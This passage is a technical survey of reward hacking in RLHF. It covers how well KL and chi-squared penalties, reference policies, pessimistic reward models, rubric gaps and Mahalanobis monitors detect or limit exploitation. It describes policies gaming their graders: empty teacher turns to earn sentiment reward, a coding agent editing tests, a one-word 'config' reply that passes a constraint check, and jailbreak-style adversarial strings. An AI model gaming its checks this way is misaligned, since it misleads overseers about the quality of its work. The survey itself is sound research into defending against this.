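When the errors are ten times as large, the policy can produce them a tenth as often for the same gain, while the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities grows by only 2.3. If the chance of an error above x were e⁻ˣ instead, that logarithm would grow about as fast as the errors themselves. A gain of 1,000 points would then require a KL divergence of roughly 1,000 nats.

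The outcome is "catastrophic" only in the sense that optimisation produces a huge reward without improving true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as KL approaches zero, so the policy need not be worse on average than before.

The problem extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only responses that score above a threshold, with errors that are independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, a fixed share of the gain in score reflects higher quality, as Gao and colleagues' formula shows. But if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected responses falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises.

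Kwa and colleagues say that these policies are one family of high-scoring policies and that training might not lead to them. An algorithm that learns from sampled responses would need about a trillion samples to find a response with a probability of 10⁻¹². A reward of a million would also be obvious in the training logs. But someone who read only the finished policy's responses could easily miss the problem, because 999 in 1,000 would look normal.

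### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

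Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly, using a method that attackers had developed to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best string it found scored about 2.2, but Llama's log-probability for it was −1,340. A policy that used this string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. Selecting ordinary responses with high scores would raise average reward far more for the same KL.

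These results are some evidence against the extreme case. But the study covered only two reward models, and neither 30,000 samples nor one search method can rule out a very rare, very large error among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also measured the reward, not the error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely, though possible, that heavy-tailed errors and heavy-tailed quality would cancel out and give a light-tailed reward. An AI judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't produce a heavy-tailed reward.

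But light tails don't prevent ordinary exploitation. Policies have exploited judges with capped scores, and Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall when policies were optimized against learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. They think the decline Gao and colleagues saw most likely occurred because error and quality were not independent, but they allow that those reward models may have had heavy tails.

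Even an unbiased grader can fail in this way. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for responses whose quality is between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. A response of quality 8 is so rare that a score of 8 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error. The expected quality of responses that score above a threshold stays at about 1 or lower, however high a developer sets the threshold.

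### Chi-squared divergence

One proposed remedy is to replace KL with a divergence that grows faster when a policy makes rare responses common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 )

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. In the three-response example, where training moved C from 0.1 to 0.4, chi-squared is 1.05 and KL is 0.347. The difference is much greater for rare responses. If a policy always uses an exploit that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, its chi-squared divergence is 99 and its KL is 4.6. If the reference policy uses the exploit only 0.1% of the time, chi-squared rises to 999, while KL rises only to 6.9. The policy with the million-point errors is 0.02 nats from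 the reference policy, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000,000. Using larger and rarer errors for the same gain doesn't reduce the chi-squared divergence.

Chi-squared also gives a simpler guarantee than the square-root bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the grader's average error can change by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The bound uses the ordinary standard deviation, so the error doesn't have to be sub-Gaussian. In the example where the grader overrates one response in 1,000, the policy at 2 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 148. The limit is 0.316 × √148, or about 3.85, and the average error rises by exactly this amount. The bound gives no guarantee if the error's standard deviation is infinite.

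Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on true quality. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward under the reference policy. If both gains are in standard deviations of the reference policy's rewards, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

If the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. The result suggests a penalty on √χ² with a coefficient of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A developer can estimate r and the standard deviation before training by having a reference evaluator score the reference policy's responses, though rare errors missing from the sample would make the estimate of r too high. No comparable rule exists for the coefficient of a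 KL penalty.

The experiments compare the two divergences in five settings, three of which appear below. The RLHF setting follows Gao and colleagues' design, with a large reward model as the reference evaluator. In the second, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the third, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five policies for each condition and report the median true reward at the best coefficient.

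| | RLHF | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared between actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL between situations and actions | – | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared between situations and actions | – | −47.6 | 9.17 |

For RLHF, either penalty prevented the collapse, and their medians differed by only 0.13, less than KL's standard deviation between runs (0.27). Chi-squared was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and worked over a wider range of coefficients. The wider range could matter more than the difference in medians, because choosing the best coefficient required the true reward.

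The last two rows of the table use a different kind of distance, based on how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In the insulin task, switching to this kind of distance made far more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of distance are equivalent, so the RLHF column has no separate results. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

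A larger difference between the two divergences appears in preference training without a separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The resulting method, χPO, combines chi-squared and KL regularisation. (Their definition of chi-squared has an extra factor of one half.)

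The change reduces how much training can raise a response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply that probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the average win rate over three runs.

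| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO settings, in the first row, the methods perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO still works with a weak penalty or long training, either of which severely degrades DPO. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL. The experiment doesn't compare policies at equal KL, so some of the benefit may come simply from holding the policy closer to the reference.

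### The need for a good reference policy

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare good responses as heavily as rare exploits. If the reference policy answers a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always gives that answer has a chi-squared divergence of 999. Huang and colleagues show that χPO is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as any whose responses the reference policy gives reasonably often, but the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to how rare those responses are.

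A weak reference policy can therefore make any such penalty unhelpful. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties on the insulin and tomato tasks and on traffic and pandemic simulations. They concluded that their reference policies were not good enough for any of the divergence-based methods they tried.

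The paper's own method uses the reference policy for comparison instead of holding the trained policy close to it. Simulated judges compare the two policies' behaviour, and the method lowers the proxy reward where that reward conflicts with their judgments. The method matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks, even when the reference policy started with random weights. The judgments came from the true reward function, so the results show what the method can achieve with correct feedback, not how well it would work with human judges. None of the tasks involved a language model.

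The source of the preference data matters too. Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three possible responses in which a bad response appears in the data only once. If its true reward is one point below that of the response it is compared with, annotators prefer it 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO and χPO can then learn to favour it from that one label. With a probability of at least about 10%, the trained policy falls more than 0.15 points short of the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For χPO, the result holds when β is at most one third. The best policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy, so the failure doesn't depend on good responses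 being too unlikely under the reference policy.

### A reference policy that only imitates

The usual reference policy is a model trained to imitate people. A policy can stay close to that model while doing something no person would do. Suppose people never insult customers, but the model does 1% of the time. People's behaviour is then only 0.01 nats from the model's. A policy identical to the model has a reference KL of zero, but its divergence from people's behaviour is infinite.

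*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that even an ideal imitator would have this problem in new situations. This imitator gives a weight to every computer program that could have produced its training data, and halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any program that imitates people well, a longer one could behave identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and then maximise reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the data can't reduce the longer one's weight relative to the shorter one's.

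If the extra instructions took 20 bits, a policy that switched to maximising reward after the event would add at most about 14 nats to the KL divergence in total, however long it continued. More training data would help only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly. Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem doesn't give a usable threshold for them.

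The accompanying experiment tests part of the argument on a real model. A policy played a teacher in conversation with a student, whose lines came from the Mixtral base model. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. The reference policy was also Mixtral. The researchers limited the policy's total KL to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, or about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

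The policies learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student's reply was then often empty too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and therefore more rewards. With a limit of 20 nats, the policy used much of the allowed KL divergence to establish the pattern of empty turns. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more of them, so each one added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat limit was too tight for that change, and the policy trained under it produced empty turns less reliably.

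GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policies 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policies 88.7%. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Since ln 22,000 is about 10, the 10-nat policies were probably more than 10 nats from the conversations Mixtral had learned to imitate.

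The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy hadn't learned to earn much reward. The grader was also a crude sentiment score, not a reward model trained on preferences. The result shows that obvious exploitation can happen within a limit of 10 nats, but not how often it happens with better graders.

The paper proposes a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of its plausible hypotheses, and requests human help when the hypotheses disagree. With high probability, every policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the people being imitated, so limiting KL divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from those people. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

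### Wording and plans

The silent teacher illustrates a more general argument that KL constrains a policy's wording more than its plans. Reference KL adds up how surprising each token is given everything before it. Once a response has started on a plan, the reference model tends to continue that plan, so the remaining tokens add little to the KL.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing program pass its tests, and the reference policy edits the tests in 1% of attempts. A policy that always edits them has a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. If it writes the edits just as the reference policy would, the hundreds of tokens in them add no further divergence. Now suppose a document has 30 places where the reference policy replaces a common word with a synonym 20% of the time. Always choosing the synonym produces a divergence of 30 × ln 5, or 48 nats,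 though few readers would notice the change.

Averaging over tokens makes the imbalance worse. In the teaching experiment, the researchers also ran longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowered the average per token. Empty turns remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The researchers therefore recommend considering total KL rather than KL per token. Even the total reflects only how rarely the reference policy would adopt a plan, so a harmful plan that it already adopts fairly often adds little to it.

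## Large divergence without exploitation

A KL alarm can also go off for a policy that has improved by moving far from the reference policy. This can happen when training changes things the grader doesn't score, such as layout, or when a task calls for responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

### Changes that the grader ignores

Reference KL splits exactly into two parts:

reference KL = KL between the two policies' score distributions + average KL among responses with the same score

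Only the first part can change the average proxy reward. In the three-response example, training raised the probability of C, the highest-scoring response, from 10% to 40%, which accounts for about 0.31 of the 0.35 nats. The other 0.04 comes from a shift in probability between A and B, which have equal scores.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor, so none of its divergence comes from favouring some of those responses over others. In practice, when a response scores well, a training update makes everything in it more probable, including an opening phrase or a layout that had nothing to do with the score. Gao and colleagues call such changes orthogonal to the reward.

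Suppose the reference policy uses a bulleted list in 5% of its replies and ends 2% of them with a question, independently of each other. If the trained policy always does both and neither habit affects the grade, the two habits add at least ln 20 + ln 50, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. That is in the middle of Roitman's "healthy range", even if the policy has learned nothing else.

Doubling the average reply length can add little KL divergence by itself. If the reference policy has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence and the trained policy has a 10% chance, the average reply grows from five sentences to ten, but the change in stopping adds only 0.37 nats. Any drift in wording adds more, and this accumulates over the longer reply.

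Changes that earn no reward are not exploitation, though users may still dislike them.

### A reward model that expects optimisation

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained policies that moved very far from the reference policy without losing quality. They argue that KL is only a rough proxy for how unreliable the reward model's scores have become, so they trained the reward model to make those scores more conservative.

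The PET method begins with an ordinary reward model and trains it further. At each step, the starting policy generates 64 responses to a prompt, and PET selects the one the reward model scores highest. Training then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy, while still fitting the reward model to the annotators' comparisons. High scores that the comparisons don't support should therefore fall.

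The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter models as both policy and reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons. PPO training gave the following results.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Reference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
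| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A KL threshold of 20 nats would flag both unpenalised policies, although only one had become worse. Raising it to 150 nats would separate them, but nobody could have chosen that number in advance.

The last row is better evidence that a large KL can be harmless than that it is useful. Its KL is twelve times that of the ordinary reward model with a penalty, but its win rate is only 0.6 points higher. With the pessimistic reward model, however, the penalty lowered the win rate by almost five points. All four KL values may be higher than usual, because Xu and colleagues ran the reference policy at a temperature of 0.1 and may have computed KL at that temperature too.

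In a second task, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same language model labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so the scoring matched the labelling criterion exactly. The unpenalised PET policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. This score measures only positive sentiment, so it would not detect repetitive or empty praise.

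### Long reasoning with an answer key

Models have more obvious reason to diverge from the original when they are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore drops the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original, but a reasoning model can diverge a long way during training, so the penalty is unnecessary.

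The recipe also replaces the reward model with a rule, because reward models are prone to exploitation. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. To make matching reliable, the researchers converted the answers to integers. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they had a language model rewrite the problem to ask for a + b + c.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30 when trained with plain GRPO. The DAPO paper attributes this gain to five other changes, which it adds one at a time, and doesn't test the KL penalty separately.

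The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares multi-stage training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.001). In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model until the KL divergence was close to zero, and the policy's AIME score then improved little. This is fairly direct evidence that the policy needed some divergence from the reference model to keep improving.

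Other recipes succeeded with a KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several recipes that omit it and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that keep it and also report large gains. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made relatively little difference when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) supports using the penalty for long runs, partly to protect against spurious rewards, but resets the reference policy from time to time because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training. Lambert describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe has none.

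Long reasoning doesn't always require a large KL divergence. But when an answer key determines the reward, a large divergence is weak evidence of exploitation, because changes in the reasoning can raise the reward only by producing more correct answers.

### A check that covers only half the task

Automatic checks can be easy to exploit when they cover only part of what the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with an added constraint that a program can verify. In one case, a user wanted a piece of code explained without any word being used more than five times. A policy trained on the check alone replied "config", which met the constraint but did not explain the code.

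Their remedy, CALIF, also uses the likelihood of the response given the same request without the constraint. This likelihood is computed with the frozen reference policy and averaged per token. Before training, the researchers sample two responses from the reference policy, one to the request with the constraint and one to the request without it. The likelihood of the first is the lower bound, and the likelihood of the second is usually the upper bound.

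Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.9 nats per token. A response that passes the check gets a reward of 1.1 if its log-likelihood per token is between the bounds, 1 if it is lower, and 0 if it is higher, because very predictable text is often repetitive. When every response to a prompt passes the check and none is above the upper bound, the 0.1 bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO scales up this small difference.

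The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | β | Constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Check only | 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Check only | 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| Check plus uncapped likelihood bonus | 0.001 | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| CALIF | 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

A strong KL penalty prevented the exploitation by stopping almost all the learning. CALIF kept about a third of the improvement in meeting constraints without losing quality. The uncapped bonus led to a new exploit, in which responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and became highly repetitive.

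Without the KL penalty (β = 0), CALIF still raised the share of constraints met and largely preserved quality, so the penalty was not what prevented exploitation. These runs are weaker evidence about large divergence, because Yoon and colleagues report no KL values for them. CALIF also still depends on the reference policy, which it uses to score the answer to the request rather than to penalise every departure from that policy.

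PET, DAPO and CALIF all make the grader harder to exploit. PET lowers scores that the comparisons don't support, DAPO checks answers against an answer key, and CALIF rewards part of the task that the original check left out. How much a large KL divergence should worry a developer therefore depends on the grader used in training.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

KL may be better at predicting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task, than at predicting reward exploitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL measured only on the new task's prompts could predict forgetting. That would be useful because nobody can list, and therefore test, every skill a large model has.

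One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, it compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across dozens of settings. The reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. The study then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less.

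To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough that they could train networks on it to completion many times. A network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so "0" is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost.

Many policies solve this task perfectly. Suppose the network initially gives even digits a total probability of 50% for a picture of a 4, including 5% for "0". Rescaling the even digits to sum to one gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the initial network, while always answering "0" gives ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because it reinforces correct answers that the network already gives, whereas supervised training moves towards whatever labels the developer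 supplies.

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted quadratic curves to forgetting against several measures of change, with the following results.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL weighted by the starting model's probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL weighted by the trained model's probabilities | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction to reference KL, but reference KL (second row) did almost as well. The most convincing test changed the KL while keeping the training method the same. Supervised training on labels from whichever perfect solution had the smallest KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

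In the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but later results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured the same KL for two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. The table gives some results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with forgetting measured as the average fall in accuracy on other tasks.

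| New task | Training | KL | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Supervised | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| General knowledge | Supervised | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Arithmetic | Supervised | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Arithmetic | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The supervised arithmetic model had about 20 times the KL of the instruction-following model but forgot slightly less. The reinforcement learning model in the last row also had a higher KL than the instruction-following model, but it forgot nothing. Within each task, though, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. KL therefore seems more useful for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks.

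Chen and colleagues also trained models with and without a KL penalty and mostly found a similar balance between learning and forgetting. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because it trains the model on its own responses.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on models learning new facts from documents. The correlations between KL and forgetting were 0.22 to 0.54 for invented news articles, but three of the four were negative for biomedical documents. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so none is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the study neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

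*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) may explain why the prediction works unevenly. It proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the KL measured on the earlier task's prompts. Staying close to the old policy on the new task therefore protects old skills only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. A developer worried about a particular skill should measure KL on prompts that use it, or test the skill directly.

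Supervised training has no proxy reward to exploit, yet it caused the most forgetting in both comparisons with reinforcement learning. It is reasonable to retest old skills when KL is large, but a policy could pass all those tests while exploiting its grader on the new task.

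## Signals other than distance from the reference policy

Reference KL grows with every change in a policy's wording, whether or not the change affects quality. Researchers have therefore tested signals more closely related to quality or to the grader's errors. One is the gradient norm, which rose as exploitation began in the school maths runs. Some of these signals look promising, but most need something that reference KL doesn't, such as a rubric, a specially trained reward model or answers of known quality.

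### The same policy with and without the rubric

The self-internalization gap is Mahmoud and colleagues' cheaper alternative to measuring the exploitation rate with a panel. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric for a prompt in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses, and they repeat this for 300 prompts. They then compute the log-probability of every response twice under the same policy, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the user's prompt, as in training. The gap is

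gap = average of [ ln π(y | x) − ln π(y | x, rubric) ] / (number of tokens in y)

where x is the prompt and y is a response that the policy wrote with the rubric. If a response averages −0.8 nats per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it, its gap is −0.2. The average is negative because the responses come from the policy with the rubric. Its size is an estimate, per token, of the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap near zero means that the policy now answers much as it would if it had the rubric.

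In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score across checkpoints at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. The gap kept closing to the end with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge it closed only until partway through training, then levelled off or widened.

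The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise early and flatten later will correlate strongly. The timing is most informative in the runs with the weaker judge, because with the stronger judge everything peaked near the end. In medicine, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

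In these three runs, either method of choosing a checkpoint would have led to only a small loss. A developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with between 0.45% and 1.81% for one who chose the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

### Why this KL can work where reference KL may not

Suppose a policy can give either a specific answer or a vague one that the judge overrates. With the rubric in its instructions, it gives the specific answer 80% of the time. Without the rubric, it starts at 30%, and training can then raise or lower that rate.

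| Policy without the rubric | Specific answer | Vague answer | Reference KL | KL between the policy with the rubric and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.53 |
| After improving | 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| After exploiting the judge | 12% | 88% | 0.09 | 1.22 |

KL divergence from the reference policy is the same whether the policy improves or gets worse, but divergence from a better policy falls when the policy improves and rises when it gets worse.

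The example assumes that the policy's behaviour when given the rubric stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both runs with the weaker judge by having the panel grade responses the policy wrote when given the rubric. In medicine, these responses scored between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary responses. The starting model already scored 0.75 when given the rubric, so the ordinary responses were compared with good ones from the beginning.

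Some irrelevant changes also cancel out in the gap. If training teaches the policy to end every reply with a question, with or without the rubric, reference KL rises but the gap barely changes. Longer responses don't seem to explain the results either. Responses grew more with the weaker judge than with the stronger one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weaker judge.

The same cancellation could hide an exploit that the policy uses with and without the rubric. The panel's check on the rubric-guided responses might catch the exploit, but a developer would then need the panel that the gap is supposed to replace.

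The gap also can't detect what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric. A developer relying on the gap would have kept training. The gap can therefore indicate when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric, but not whether meeting the rubric improves the answers.

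Measuring this signal requires generating 3,000 new responses per checkpoint, while reference KL can be computed from responses that training has already produced. The prompts also need rubrics, and nobody has shown that a general instruction such as "be helpful" would work instead.

### Outliers inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also measures distance from the starting policy, but in a reward model's internal representation of each response. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, converts a response into a list of numbers, s, and computes the score from s alone. Training maximises

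log-probability of the annotators' choices − β · KL( p(s | response) ‖ normal distribution )

The penalty uses a KL divergence between distributions of internal numbers, not between policies. It limits how much information s carries about the response, so s should mostly keep what helps predict preferences. A change of wording that annotators don't care about should then leave s almost the same, even if it adds several nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy.

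To find outliers, the researchers compute s for many responses from the model before reinforcement learning, along with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new response's Mahalanobis distance from them is

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean, relative to how much responses usually vary in that direction. Suppose s, the vector representing a response, has two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first component, and 4 if it differs only in the second.

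If the starting model's values of s follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a response from the starting model would be at least as far from the mean as a given response. In the example, the probabilities are 61% and 0.03%. The researchers flag responses for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and track the flagged share during training. At that threshold, about 1% of responses would be flagged even if the policy had not changed.

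The researchers compared the distance measure with labels from GPT-4, which marked responses as reward exploitation if they had known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. Across four policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the marked responses consistently had much larger distances than the others. When the researchers trained policies against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only as a monitor, the share of responses flagged stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The policies' win rates against the starting model also fell late in these runs.

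The method needs this special kind of reward model because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploitation. In a comparison using Llama 2 responses to general instructions, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the labelled responses, but two simpler distance measures did not.

The separation is encouraging, but a developer can't use it to predict how many false alarms a 1% threshold would produce. GPT-4 also looked for a short list of known faults, so it may have classified more fluent exploits as normal responses. A much better answer could also be an outlier because the starting model never wrote anything like it. The good responses in these experiments stayed close to the starting model's, but they might not in a task such as long mathematical reasoning.

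The researchers also replaced the reference KL penalty with one based on Mahalanobis distance, which gives an indirect comparison of the two measures. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy with the Mahalanobis penalty to the one with the KL penalty when InfoRM was the grader for both. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
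|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% | 16.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |

The Mahalanobis penalty did better everywhere, but its advantage was small on the harmlessness prompts, where exploitation was more common. Much of the gain may therefore come from allowing useful changes that a KL penalty would discourage, rather than from preventing more exploitation.

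### Predicting exploitation from several signals

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested whether KL and several other measurements could predict exploitation one checkpoint ahead. The policies were about the size of GPT-2. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

Abahana compared replies to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints. A comparison counted as exploitation if the reward model's score rose while the Anthropic judge's score fell. If both fell, it counted as a collapse. If the judge's score rose while the reward model's fell, it counted as an improvement that the reward model failed to detect. The table gives the results for ordinary PPO runs. Its third and last columns are calculated from the study's counts.

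| KL penalty β | Comparisons | Both scores changed | Exploitation | Exploitation, as a share of cases where both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 47% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 27% | 7.4% | 28% |
| 0.005 | 128 | 5% | 0.8% | 1 of 7 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 9% | 0.8% | 1 of 11 |
| 0.03 | 128 | 27% | 9.4% | 34% |

Exploitation was most common without a penalty, but the strongest penalty had the second-highest share. These runs differed in other settings too, and Abahana did not repeat them with different random seeds, so the table can't isolate the effect of β.

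The labels may also contain a lot of noise. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, about a quarter of the cases where both changed would count as exploitation. The actual shares at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.03 were only slightly higher. Most of the difference in exploitation between penalties seems to come from how often the scores changed.

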